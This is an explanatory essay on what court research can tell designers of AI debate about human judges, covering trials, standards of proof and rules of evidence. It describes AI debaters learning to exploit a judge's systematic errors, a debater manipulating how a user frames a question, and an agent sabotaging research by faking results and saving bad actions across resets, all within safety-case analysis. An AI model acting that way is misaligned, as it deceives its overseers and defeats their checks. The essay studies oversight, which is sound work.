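# What court research can and cannot tell us about human judges of AI debates

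## How a trial and an AI debate work, and why they are compared

AI debate is a procedure for getting true answers out of AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a debate judge, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed the procedure to address a weakness in ordinary training, in which people judge the quality of a system's output. Such training works as long as people can tell good output from bad. When an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice, a second AI system of equal strength can help them find it if it has an incentive to expose the flaw.

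Courts have used a similar arrangement for centuries. Each side in a trial has a skilled advocate, and the judge or jury deciding the case often knows less about the matter than the witnesses do. Researchers have studied at length how much training matters for these decision-makers and whether they improve with experience. This research could help anyone who has to choose or train people to judge AI debates, but how much it helps depends on how similar the two procedures are, which is hard to check.

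### An AI debate, step by step

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The debate judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Play ends when a debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

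The debaters in this exchange follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing the beaches, the air fares and the February temperatures, so the debate judge has to settle only the last small point. If both debaters are strong, one of them running out of replies is also evidence about the lines that neither chose to pursue. All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support the claim with formal guarantees for idealised judges, but treat whether it holds for real people as a question for experiments.

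Experimenters usually change one rule. They assign the answers, one right and one wrong, so that they have a ground truth to score the verdict against. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took their questions from a collection of reading-comprehension problems about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the debate judge had not. In the main experiment people played the debaters, standing in for future AI systems. The judge began by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that everyone took turns. A debater's turn ran to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. On each of their own turns the judge could ask questions, revise the probabilities, and either stop or pay a small penalty for another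 round. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended at 80% on the right answer scored about −0.42. The same judge at 80% on the wrong answer scored about −2.42. Under this rule people do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe.

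A more recent version looks closer to what a developer might run. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aviation and "mirror life". Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Members of the public with no expertise in the subject gave an answer and a confidence level, read the finished debate, and answered again. Unlike the judges in the earlier experiment, they could not question the debaters.

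To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would see as much argument per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a pessimistic model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI systems to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this method trains a system to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by assigning the AI a false answer in half the sessions.

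The judge's verdict can be used to train the debaters. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a scheme in which, if a human judge is 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B a small penalty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model as the judge and collected eight independent votes from it on each debate. If six went to the first debater, that debater's reward was 0.75 and its opponent's was 0.25. Paying people for every verdict would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict a human judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. They also pointed out that after training, the system can give its opening answer without holding a debate.

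So a verdict in training matters only because it changes how the debaters behave next time. A random mistake by the judge does limited harm, because the next hundred verdicts will mostly correct it. But if a judge makes the same mistake every time, the debaters learn to induce it. Researchers call the result judge hacking, in which debaters win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

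The verdict can also serve as advice. A person with a real question reads the debate, decides on an answer and acts on it. The debaters do not adapt to the verdict in this case, but Michael and colleagues discuss another difficulty. In an experiment, the right answer is the one the question's author marked as right. A user's question may be vague, and the best answer may depend on who is asking and why. The debaters would have to find that out, and a manipulative debater could persuade the user to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

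### A trial with two economists

Suppose a chain of bakeries sues three flour mills in an American federal court for fixing prices. The case is invented but typical. Each side has advocates, who have a duty to argue for their client by any means the rules allow. Before the trial, the sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. Each side also hires an economist as an expert witness, whom the court allows to give opinions because of their special knowledge. The bakeries' economist compares flour prices during the alleged conspiracy with prices in earlier years and finds that the mills charged 12% too much. The mills' economist accounts for the cost of wheat and energy in the same calculation and finds almost no overcharge.

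The fact-finder, who may be a jury or a court judge sitting alone, now has to decide which calculation is better. Where there is a jury, the court judge still rules on questions of law, including what the jury may hear. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in American federal courts, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admitted unless another rule excludes it. One of the many exclusion rules lets the court judge keep out relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Another would stop the bakeries from using an old price-fixing scandal only to suggest that a mill is the sort of company that fixes prices. The economists can testify before the jury only if the court judge finds their methods reliable enough.

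The evidence that passes these checks makes up the record. The fact-finder must decide on the record alone, so a juror who looks up historical wheat prices at home has broken the rules, even if the figures are correct.

The bakeries carry the burden of proof. The usual standard of proof in a civil case is that the claim is more likely true than not. If the jurors find the two economists equally convincing, the bakeries lose, but the verdict does not mean that the mills did nothing wrong. An AI debate has no such rule unless someone adds one. A debate judge who finds both sides equally convincing can say 50%, and the debaters' rewards will reflect that.

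The losing side may appeal. The higher court works from the same record, looks mainly for errors of law, and largely defers to the fact-finder on the facts. Neither that court nor anyone else is likely to reconsider which economist had the better model of flour prices. The case ends with a judgment that binds the parties, and usually no later event shows whether the fact-finder was right.

### What courts might have to offer

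Debate researchers have noticed the resemblance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares the debate judge to a fact-finder who was not present at the events and so does not know what happened. The field also adopted some courtroom vocabulary early. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in 2019, includes a "cross-examination" idea. The two economists are a closer parallel than the absent fact-finder, though. A juror who hears an eyewitness lacks information but understands what the witness is talking about, whereas a juror who hears two economists disagree about a regression may be unable to follow either of them. Irving and colleagues designed debate for the second situation.

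The law of evidence offers the most direct reason to borrow from courts. A trial is one of the few settings in which people argue for high stakes, before a human adjudicator, under rules that limit what they may say. The Federal Rules of Evidence list finding the truth among their aims, and many exclusion rules exist because fact-finders make predictable mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a witness's past convictions. If lawyers have learned over generations which arguments mislead people, a designer of AI debates could use the rules as a list of moves to watch for. The designer could also enforce the rules by training debaters not to make those moves, or by having a mediator remove them before the debate judge reads the transcript.

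One gap in this argument is that a rule's long survival suggests only that it suits the legal system, which has other aims besides true verdicts. The people who wrote the rules may also have been wrong about what misleads a jury. A defender can answer that rules outside the law of evidence mostly serve those other aims. Time limits on lawsuits serve finality, and the demanding standard of proof in criminal cases reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. Some evidence rules do openly sacrifice truth, such as the privilege that keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court, but they are few and courts read them narrowly. This is a fair answer about the purpose of the rules, but it does much less to address the possibility that the people who wrote them were mistaken, because a rule meant to help juries reach true verdicts may not do so.

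Michael and colleagues ask which complaints about adversarial trials would still apply to AI debate. Advocates differ in skill. American prosecutors tend to have more money than the defence and better access to police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers hold evidence back to ambush their opponents, and proceedings become so expensive that people accept plea bargains against their own interests. Much of this looks fixable with AI, because the same model can argue both sides and long debates are far easier to run between machines than in a courtroom. But the old objection that two opposing versions of the facts need not add up to a true one would still apply. Some legal systems respond to it by having a neutral magistrate run the investigation. Michael and colleagues don't think this would work for AI, since a neutral AI magistrate would already have to seek the truth, and getting an AI system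 to do that is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued more broadly that whether debate works depends partly on facts about people, which machine-learning researchers are not trained to establish. They named law among the fields that could help. Because language models could not yet hold a serious debate, they proposed experiments with people in all the roles. They guessed that a judge above some threshold of ability would get better answers from a debate than they could reach alone, while a judge below it would reward debaters for playing on the judge's biases. They called this threshold an intuition and did not know whether most people are above or below it. They hoped there might be "superjudges" who could be found or trained, because research on forecasting had found that some amateurs predicted world events better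 than many professionals, year after year, and that brief training in probability still showed benefits a year or more later.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the matter more pressing, because it treats human judgment as a weak point in making AI systems behave as people want. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human supervisor as "fast becoming the weak link" as AI outputs grow longer and more strategic. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgments enter at every stage of training and oversight, but their cognitive and social properties remain little studied. Carro and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection." *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists "good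 human input" among the things debate needs to work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds a reason not to rely on correcting mistakes later. Scientific fields have rejected good ideas and recovered by trying again, but a mistaken verdict that an AI system is safe could lead to its release before anyone catches the error.

### What makes an adjudicator sophisticated

If the choice of judge matters that much, it would help to know what to select for. Studies of adjudicators often use a word such as "expert" or "sophisticated" for this, which can refer to four separate things.

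Legal training teaches people what the rules are and how to apply them to facts. Experience is time spent deciding cases. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the matter in dispute, which in the flour case means economics. Reasoning ability is the capacity to follow an argument, notice a gap in it and change one's mind for good reasons. A court judge with twenty years on the bench has plenty of training and experience but may never have run a regression, while a statistics teacher on the jury knows regression but has no legal training or experience deciding cases. Court judges differ from students in both legal training and experience, and perhaps in reasoning ability, so a study that compares the two groups cannot show which of these caused any difference between them.

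Separating subject knowledge from other kinds of expertise is especially important in AI debate. An adjudicator who already knows the answer does not need the debate, and experimenters exclude such people. Irving and Askell make the same distinction when they ask whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often does not, but that the ability to evaluate arguments might. The participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment do not fit neatly into the legal categories. Of the 19 who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 were undergraduates from a university debate team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years on Jewish legal reasoning. They had practice in argument, but a court would not count that as a law degree or as experience on the bench.

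### When a finding carries over

A finding about adjudicators in court applies to AI debate only so far as four features of the two settings match.

Court research can inform us about debate judges only when the tasks are similar. Choosing between two economists' accounts of flour prices resembles judging a debate, while sentencing an offender does not. Even in the flour trial, jurors can watch a witness hesitate, whereas a debate judge usually reads text. Michael and colleagues even hid how long each debater took to write, because liars often needed longer.

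The comparison also requires a similar measure of success. In debate experiments, researchers check verdicts against known correct answers. Courts seldom have such answers, so researchers who study them use what court files contain, such as appeals and reversals.

Trials and AI debates also differ in how their cases are selected. Most lawsuits settle, and those that reach a verdict are unusual, often because each side thought it could win. In AI debates, a developer picks the questions, and debaters gradually shift during training towards whatever arguments their judge handles badly.

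The last feature is the capability gap, meaning how far the parties or witnesses exceed the adjudicator in knowledge, reasoning and persuasion. An economist who testifies knows more economics than a juror, but is no cleverer in general than many jurors and has not practised persuading that juror thousands of times. Courts cannot set this gap deliberately, but researchers can when the judge is a model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) does so by pairing weaker judges with stronger debaters.

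Research on American antitrust cases has found that court judges with some training in economics are appealed less often. Their task is fairly similar to a debate judge's, at least where the dispute depended on rival economists. But appeal rates don't directly measure accuracy. A party appeals when it expects to gain more than the appeal costs, so fewer appeals could mean more accurate decisions, but they could equally mean opinions that leave the loser's lawyers less to attack. The finding also covers only cases that did not settle. And a short course could plausibly narrow the gap between the judges and the experts, who were human beings using textbook methods, but a course of the same length may do little against an AI debater that has learned from thousands of verdicts what its judge tends to miss. The finding gives a developer a reason to try teaching debate judges some of the subject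 and then score their verdicts against known answers, but not a reason to expect better verdicts.

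## Legal theory: legitimacy, finality and the burden of proof

Researchers can learn only a little from appeal rates about whether court judges get the facts right. Many legal scholars would also say that getting the facts right is only part of a court judge's job. If so, a good court judge could still do badly on a test designed for debate judges. To interpret a study of court judges, it helps to know what else they are trying to do and how sure they have to be before they decide.

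### What trials are for besides the truth

The US Supreme Court wrote in 1966 that "the basic purpose of a trial is the determination of truth." It was more careful in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the 1993 case that set new standards for scientific testimony, where it noted important differences between looking for the truth in a courtroom and in a laboratory. In *Of truth, in science and in law*, Haack doubts that a trial is exactly a search for truth, even when the only question is who pulled the trigger.

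Hart and McNaughton (1959), in *Evidence and Inference in the Law*, start from the same simple kind of case. Everyone agrees on the rule and the parties dispute one fact, such as whether the defendant fired the fatal shot or whether a claimant is the child of the man whose estate the court is dividing. Here the law comes closest to other fields that reason from evidence, but Hart and McNaughton still find its problems quite different. One difference is that a court cannot leave the question open, as a historian can. It has to decide when the parties ask, on the evidence they have brought, because otherwise they will go on fighting, perhaps by worse means. A verdict that ends the dispute is therefore useful even if nobody can be certain that it is correct.

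A judgment can end a quarrel only if it stays in place. In *Brown v. Allen*, a 1953 Supreme Court case about federal courts reopening state convictions, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of his own court that "we are infallible only because we are final." He observed that whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses some of them because different people see cases differently, and that a reversal does not prove that justice was better done. He thought a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He also noted that a judgment usually binds the parties even if new facts come to light. He accepted new evidence as a reason for a prisoner to ask again, but objected to arguing the same question repeatedly on the same evidence.

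Jackson's remark about reversals raises a problem for identifying good judges from court files. A court judge whom higher courts seldom reverse may be unusually accurate, or may just see cases the way higher courts do.

The legal scholar Charles Nesson argued in 1985 that verdicts also have to be acceptable to the public as statements about what happened. A conviction reinforces the rule against a crime when people take it to mean "he did it", but if they take it to mean "the evidence against him was strong enough", they may conclude that they should avoid leaving evidence.

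The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Larry Laudan defend the older view that a trial's main aim is to find out what happened. A good argument for this view is that the other aims mostly depend on accuracy. A coin toss would settle the bakeries' claim against the flour mills quickly and finally, but nobody would accept it, and a mill that had fixed prices would be as likely to pay as one that had not. Finality also does not make a verdict true. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's comparison of a court to an umpire, whose ruling on the score the players have to accept even though the umpire may have missed what happened.

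This seems to explain why people want trials, but it doesn't follow that everything a court judge does makes a true verdict more likely. Every legal system gives up some accuracy to save time and money. Since hardly anyone learns afterwards what really happened, a court could produce acceptable verdicts for years without those verdicts being especially accurate. Most AI debates don't have to settle a dispute or satisfy the public. A developer can and should reopen a debate verdict whenever better evidence turns up.

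### Disputes about truth and disputes about interests

In 1978, John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, raised a more serious difficulty for debate when they asked what kind of procedure would suit the technical questions behind public policy. American scientists and politicians had been discussing a "science court" to settle such questions. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their answer and tests some of its assumptions.

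Thibaut and Walker sorted disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone benefits from the correct answer, as scientists ideally do when they disagree about a measurement. In a "conflict of interest", whatever one side wins the other loses. They put nearly all lawsuits in this second category, including prosecutions. They also sorted procedures by who controls the evidence. The tribunal always decides the case. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, it also gathers the evidence, while in an adversarial procedure the parties investigate and choose what to present. Thibaut and Walker recommended inquisitorial procedure for cognitive conflicts, because one investigator without a stake can search systematically. They recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, because people who control their own case are more likely to feel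 that they got a fair hearing. For the rare disputes that mix the two, they proposed two stages, one to find the truth and another to decide a fair division.

Under this scheme, putting a factual question to two opposed advocates is a mistake. Some laboratory evidence supports this view. In an experiment that Sevier describes, participants gathered facts and reported them to a court, either as one side's advocate or as a neutral investigator. Both groups investigated about equally hard, but the advocates reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported helpful and harmful facts at nearly the same rate. Another experiment favored the adversarial procedure. Adjudicators who had learned how similar earlier cases ended were influenced by those outcomes under an inquisitorial procedure but not under an adversarial one, perhaps because an investigator who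 thinks the answer is obvious stops looking.

In AI debate, the question is normally a cognitive conflict, because the person asking wants the right answer. The designer deliberately adds a conflict of interest by making one debater's gain the other's loss. Thibaut and Walker would presumably prefer a neutral investigator, but Michael and colleagues' objection to an AI magistrate applies to that too. The evidence about facts suppressed by one advocate is less worrying here than in court. A prosecutor's opponent may never learn that a missing document exists, whereas a debater that is a copy of the same model and has read the same material has the omitted facts and an incentive to raise them. Suppression is therefore most worrying in debates where one side has read or computed something that the other has not.

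Thibaut and Walker also observed that facts found in science matter afterwards because they guide what people do next, whereas facts found in a lawsuit generally stop mattering once the court has divided the money or passed sentence. A verdict used to train a debater is like a scientific finding in this respect, because it shapes what the debater does next. If the fact-finder in the flour case wrongly believes the mills' economist, the bakeries lose some money, but a debate judge who wrongly rewards the same regression will train the debater to use more regressions like it.

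Sevier's experiments concern what the public thinks courts are for. In one, 300 Americans read about a driver accused of hitting a child on a rainy night. Some read that the man denied being the driver, and others that he admitted driving but denied being careless. People thought the dispute over identity was mainly about truth and the dispute over carelessness mainly about justice, contrary to Thibaut and Walker, who put all lawsuits in one category. In later experiments, people associated inquisitorial procedure with accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment, and were readier to accept a decision when the procedure matched the dispute. None of this is evidence about which procedure finds the truth more often. A developer who cited public trust in adversarial hearings as support for debate would be confusing legitimacy with accuracy.

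### How sure the adjudicator has to be

Laudan distinguishes between a legal system trying to make fewer mistakes and choosing who bears them. The standard of proof mostly determines who bears them, and a short piece of decision theory shows how.

Let p be the probability, in the fact-finder's view, that the party with the burden of proof is right. Call the cost of wrongly deciding for that party C_FP (a false positive) and the cost of wrongly deciding against it C_FN (a false negative), and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Deciding for the party then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the party is wrong with probability 1 − p. Deciding against it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The fact-finder does better to decide for the party when

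(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which, after collecting the terms in p, means deciding for the party whenever p is above the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p* is 1/2. This matches the civil standard, "more likely true than not". It is reasonable if wrongly taking money from the mills is as bad as wrongly denying it to the bakeries. If a false positive is ten times as bad, p* is 10/11, or about 91%. This ratio is one way to read the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

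*The Philosophy of Legal Proof* argues convincingly that almost any account of proof has a sharp cut-off somewhere, including one that refers only to reasonable and unreasonable doubts. A numerical threshold just makes the cut-off explicit. This answers the objection that such a threshold is arbitrary because a defendant at 91% goes to prison and a defendant at 90% goes home on almost the same evidence.

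The formula matters for research on adjudicators because it separates discrimination from the threshold, which a single accuracy score combines. Discrimination is how well someone tells true claims from false ones. The threshold is how probable a claim must seem before that person accepts it. Suppose a civil judge uses a threshold of 50% and a criminal judge uses 91%. Both hear the same 200 claims, of which 100 are true, and they assign the same probability to each claim. Their probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the claims they put at 70% are true.

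| Probability both judges give | Claims | True | False | Civil judge decides | Criminal judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | for | for |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 18 | for | against |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 42 | against | against |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 | against | against |

The civil judge accepts 20 false claims and rejects 20 true ones, and gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80%. The criminal judge accepts only 2 false claims but rejects 62 true ones, and gets 136 right, or 68%. Yet the two are equally good at telling true claims from false ones. Both score 86% on a standard measure of discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would hire the civil judge, and might wrongly attribute the gap to legal training or years on the bench.

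Which judge made the better decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the civil judge did better, with 40 mistakes to the criminal judge's 64. If accepting a false claim is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, each false claim accepted counts as ten mistakes, and the criminal judge did better, with a weighted total of 82 to the civil judge's 220.

The criminal judge wrongly rejected 31 times as many claims as it wrongly accepted, although a wrongful acceptance was treated as only ten times as bad. The ratio of errors depends on the mix of cases as well as on the threshold. If every claim had been true, for example, neither judge could have accepted a false one. So even if researchers could count wrongful acquittals and convictions, they could not work out from those counts alone what standard the court was using.

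### Why courts refuse bare statistics

Courts sometimes reject a claim even when its probability is well above the civil standard, which requires more than 50%. Suppose a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses a rule under which the driver recovers nothing.

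Shaviro also describes a starker case that Nesson invented. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard, and 24 of them join in killing a guard while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid. A prisoner picked at random has a 96% probability of being guilty, which is above the 91% that a ten-to-one ratio requires. Convicting all 25 would punish one innocent man, which counts as 10 units of harm, while acquitting them all would free 24 killers, which counts as 24. The formula therefore supports convicting everyone, but most people are reluctant to convict any of them.

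A calibrated estimator would have no difficulty reporting 96% for each prisoner. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for their debate judges, ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, that report averages about −0.24, while reporting 50% because the evidence is "only statistical" scores −1 every time. If court judges reported 50% in a debate experiment, they would seem to misunderstand the evidence, even though they would be following a rule that courts have reasons for.

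Nesson's reason is that the public cannot take a conviction on a 96% chance as a statement about what the man did, because it openly includes a 4% chance that he did nothing. Other scholars point to incentives. The 96% figure would be the same for the prisoner who hid as for the ones who killed, and a prisoner who expects to be convicted either way has less reason to hide. A more practical reason is that the statistic may describe the wrong group. A company that runs 80% of the buses in a day may run none at one in the morning, and a claimant who offers only the daily figure may not have checked the timetable, or may have checked it and chosen to leave it out.

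Courts may also just be inconsistent. Shaviro suggests that part of the reluctance may come from the starkly numerical form of the evidence. Courts convict on eyewitness testimony, which also has an error rate, but nobody tells the jury what it is. *Prison Yard* (1979), a problem for law students, asks whether we really think juries judge witnesses that accurately, or whether we find some risks of a wrong verdict more acceptable than others. It is hard to give the second answer without conceding that something besides accuracy matters.

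The argument from public acceptance does not apply to a debate judge who only has to estimate, and base rates are good evidence for such a judge. The other two arguments still partly apply. A debater may pick a reference class that favors its side, and its opponent should have a chance to point this out. And if a judge always rewards the typical answer for questions of that kind, debaters in training have little reason to examine the specific question.

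### What a debate verdict has to achieve

A criminal court has to choose among very few verdicts, whatever its degree of doubt. A few scholars have proposed sentences that shrink as the remaining doubt grows, but courts still use a threshold. For hundreds of years, Scottish juries could return "not proven" as well as "guilty" or "not guilty". Whiteley, in *Three-Verdict Problem*, finds eight plausible meanings for "not proven" and proposes that jurors use it whenever they believe neither that the accused committed the crime nor that the accused did not. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, also considers whether two verdicts are the right number.

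Mistaken verdicts are easier to deal with in training, because rewards can depend on the probability the judge assigns to each side being right, and the developer can correct a verdict later and train again. The judge can also decline to decide, which wastes little more than the question, but the developer then has to choose what reward the debaters get. A debater that expects to lose would prefer no verdict, and it will learn to confuse the argument if that makes the judge decline to decide.

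UK AISI's safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm, shows how much error such verdicts can contain. It concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works on it for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it cannot do much damage has four steps. First, training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Second, when they play that way, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training keeps that fraction from growing once the system is in use. Fourth, the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

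The argument differs most from a trial in its last step, which doesn't require anyone to show that a particular verdict is right. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and at most 1% of them are bad, which allows about ten bad actions. If serious sabotage would take a hundred, the developers are probably safe, even on UK AISI's pessimistic assumption that the agent uses every mistake to do as much harm as it can. The calculation fails if the agent can save up its bad actions from one reset to the next.

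The argument requires a limit on human judges' systematic error. It requires the same of the model that imitates them, since that model does most of the judging. UK AISI suggests measuring human error with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where judges' answers can be compared with known ones, but warns that the results may not hold in fields without known answers. It also leaves open how low the error has to be. A court judge's reputation for fairness would not help answer either question.

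Parts of the proposal resemble a burden of proof. One of the debate designs that UK AISI considers returns no answer when small changes in its input probabilities would change the result. That design would be safe on every question but useful only on those with stable answers. The proposal also has a model check each finished paper through several debates, and the developers use the paper only if every debate finds it true. If a single debate wrongly passes a bad paper 20% of the time and correctly passes a good one 90% of the time, three debates with independent errors would all pass a bad paper 0.8% of the time and a good one 73% of the time. The developers would accept far fewer bad papers but reject moderately more good ones. If instead the same misleading argument fools the judge in all three debates whenever it fools the judge in one, a bad paper still gets through 20% of the time.

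UK AISI's argument fails when a few mistakes could be catastrophic, as may be true of decisions to deploy a powerful system. If releasing a dangerous system is a hundred times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold formula gives a p* of 100/101, or about 99%. The burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that the system is safe. If a debate judge ends up 95% confident that it is safe, the developer should not release it, even though the judge found the case for safety much more convincing than the case against.

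A threshold of 99% is no use if a judge who reports 99% is wrong one time in ten. A developer could probably detect this by checking a few dozen of the judge's 99% verdicts against the correct answers, but would need about 300 without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. It is probably better for judges to report plain probabilities during training and for the burden of proof to be applied afterwards, as a threshold, when someone has a decision to make. If the burden is written into the judge's training instructions (telling the judge to count unproved references against a debater is a mild example), the debaters will adapt to it, and the one arguing that a system is unsafe may learn that raising vague doubts is enough to win.

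### Court findings that reflect role and threshold

Several kinds of finding about court judges now look less informative. If court judges decide for one side less often than laypeople who read the same file, they may only be requiring stronger proof. If they give little weight to a base rate, or set aside a relevant fact because an exclusion rule requires it, they are doing their job, and the result is little evidence of how they would estimate a probability. Judges with low reversal rates could owe them to sharing the higher court's outlook, as Jackson's remark implies. Ratings of how fair or legitimate a tribunal seems measure an impression that a debate judge mostly does not have to create.

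The court findings worth applying to AI debates come from studies in which the researcher knew the right answers and either reported both kinds of error or asked for probabilities. If a study reports only overall accuracy, or only the share of verdicts for one side, readers can't tell whether one adjudicator is more discerning than another or just more cautious.

A judge who has spent twenty years in a criminal court might still demand near-certainty, even after an experimenter explains that the two answers start out equal and that neither debater carries a burden of proof. The experimenter could easily check this by asking for a probability before asking for a verdict, then seeing whether court judges who report 70% for an answer are willing to choose it.

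## Rules of evidence and the closed record

Before a jury or a court judge reaches a verdict, someone has usually removed part of the evidence. In an AI debate, normally nobody checks what the debaters say before the judge reads it. If jurors and court judges do well partly because the law keeps the most misleading material from them, they may do worse at judging AI debates, and we could not detect this from a long record of good verdicts.

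### What the rules keep out

Under Rules 401 and 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible in the flour trial unless another rule or law excludes it, and most of the other rules are exceptions of this kind.

Rule 403 deals with unfair prejudice, among other dangers. Suppose the bakeries have an email in which a mill's sales director discusses next month's prices and then jokes about a baker whose shop burned down. The joke isn't evidence of price-fixing, but it could make jurors want to punish the mill. The court judge could have the joke blacked out, or exclude the whole email if the prices in it added little to the case. The danger must substantially outweigh the email's value as evidence, so if the two are close, the judge admits the email.

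Rule 404 stops the bakeries from using an old scandal to suggest that a mill is the sort of company that fixes prices. It bars evidence of character only as proof that someone acted in character, so the bakeries may still use earlier wrongdoing for other purposes. For example, if the sales director once belonged to a cartel that hid its prices in a code, and the mills' letters use the same code, the old case helps to show that he could read the letters.

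Rules 801 and 802 exclude hearsay, a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Suppose a baker testifies that a truck driver, who worked for neither side, told her he had heard two mill managers agree on a price. The driver did not speak under oath, the mills cannot cross-examine him, and jurors cannot watch him answer. The bakeries have to find him and call him as a witness, unless his statement fits one of about thirty exceptions. The baker could still repeat the remark to explain why she began keeping old invoices, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the driver was right. If the mills ask, the court judge must tell the jurors to use the remark only for that purpose.

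The usual justification for these rules is accuracy. Other rules exclude good evidence to serve another purpose, such as lawyer-client privilege or the rule against using settlement offers, which encourages people to negotiate. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) calls the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic. A debate judge might benefit from an intrinsic rule, but would usually lose useful evidence under an extrinsic one.

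### Are the rules only for juries?

In 1898 the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer called the law of evidence "the child of the jury system", and many lawyers have concluded that a court judge who sits alone does not need it. The Federal Rules of Evidence do apply to bench trials, which have no jury, but Wittlin (2023) shows in *Binding Hercules* that judges often relax them and admit doubtful evidence "for what it is worth". In *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, Steiner-Dillon traces this practice to a belief that judges reason more competently and objectively than laypeople, even without the rules.

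If that belief were right, a developer could recruit court judges and do without a filter. Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, argued against it. He wrote that judges seem to share many of jurors' cognitive failings, and that people, especially professionals, tend to overestimate their own abilities. A judge's confidence that she can give weak evidence its proper weight is therefore poor evidence that she can. He also argued that refusing hearsay helps even a fact-finder without these failings, because it leads to better evidence. The bakeries have to find the truck driver, a first-hand witness whom the mills can question.

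Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Which Evidence Law*, accepts the point about judges' failings. He replies that a judge sitting alone can handle hearsay by asking to hear from the driver, or by letting the lawyers know that she gives second-hand reports little weight. He also thinks scholars have to assess each rule and exception separately. For example, jurors who have never seen a victim of abuse testify may take her lowered eyes as a sign of lying, so a second-hand account might mislead them less than her own testimony. A judge who has heard many such victims is less likely to make that mistake. He speculates that in such cases the hearsay rule might help judges and harm juries. Wang (2023) would keep evidence rules in bench trials but write different ones for them.

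None of these scholars had much data. *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, another reply to Schauer, repeats his observation that there was little research on how judges reason and even less comparing them with jurors. Wittlin notes that most of the research tests whether people can disregard evidence they should not use, not whether they give certain evidence too much weight, which is the assumption behind intrinsic rules. Someone may find evidence hard to disregard because it is good, so their difficulty doesn't show that they give it too much weight.

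### Trying to ignore what one has heard

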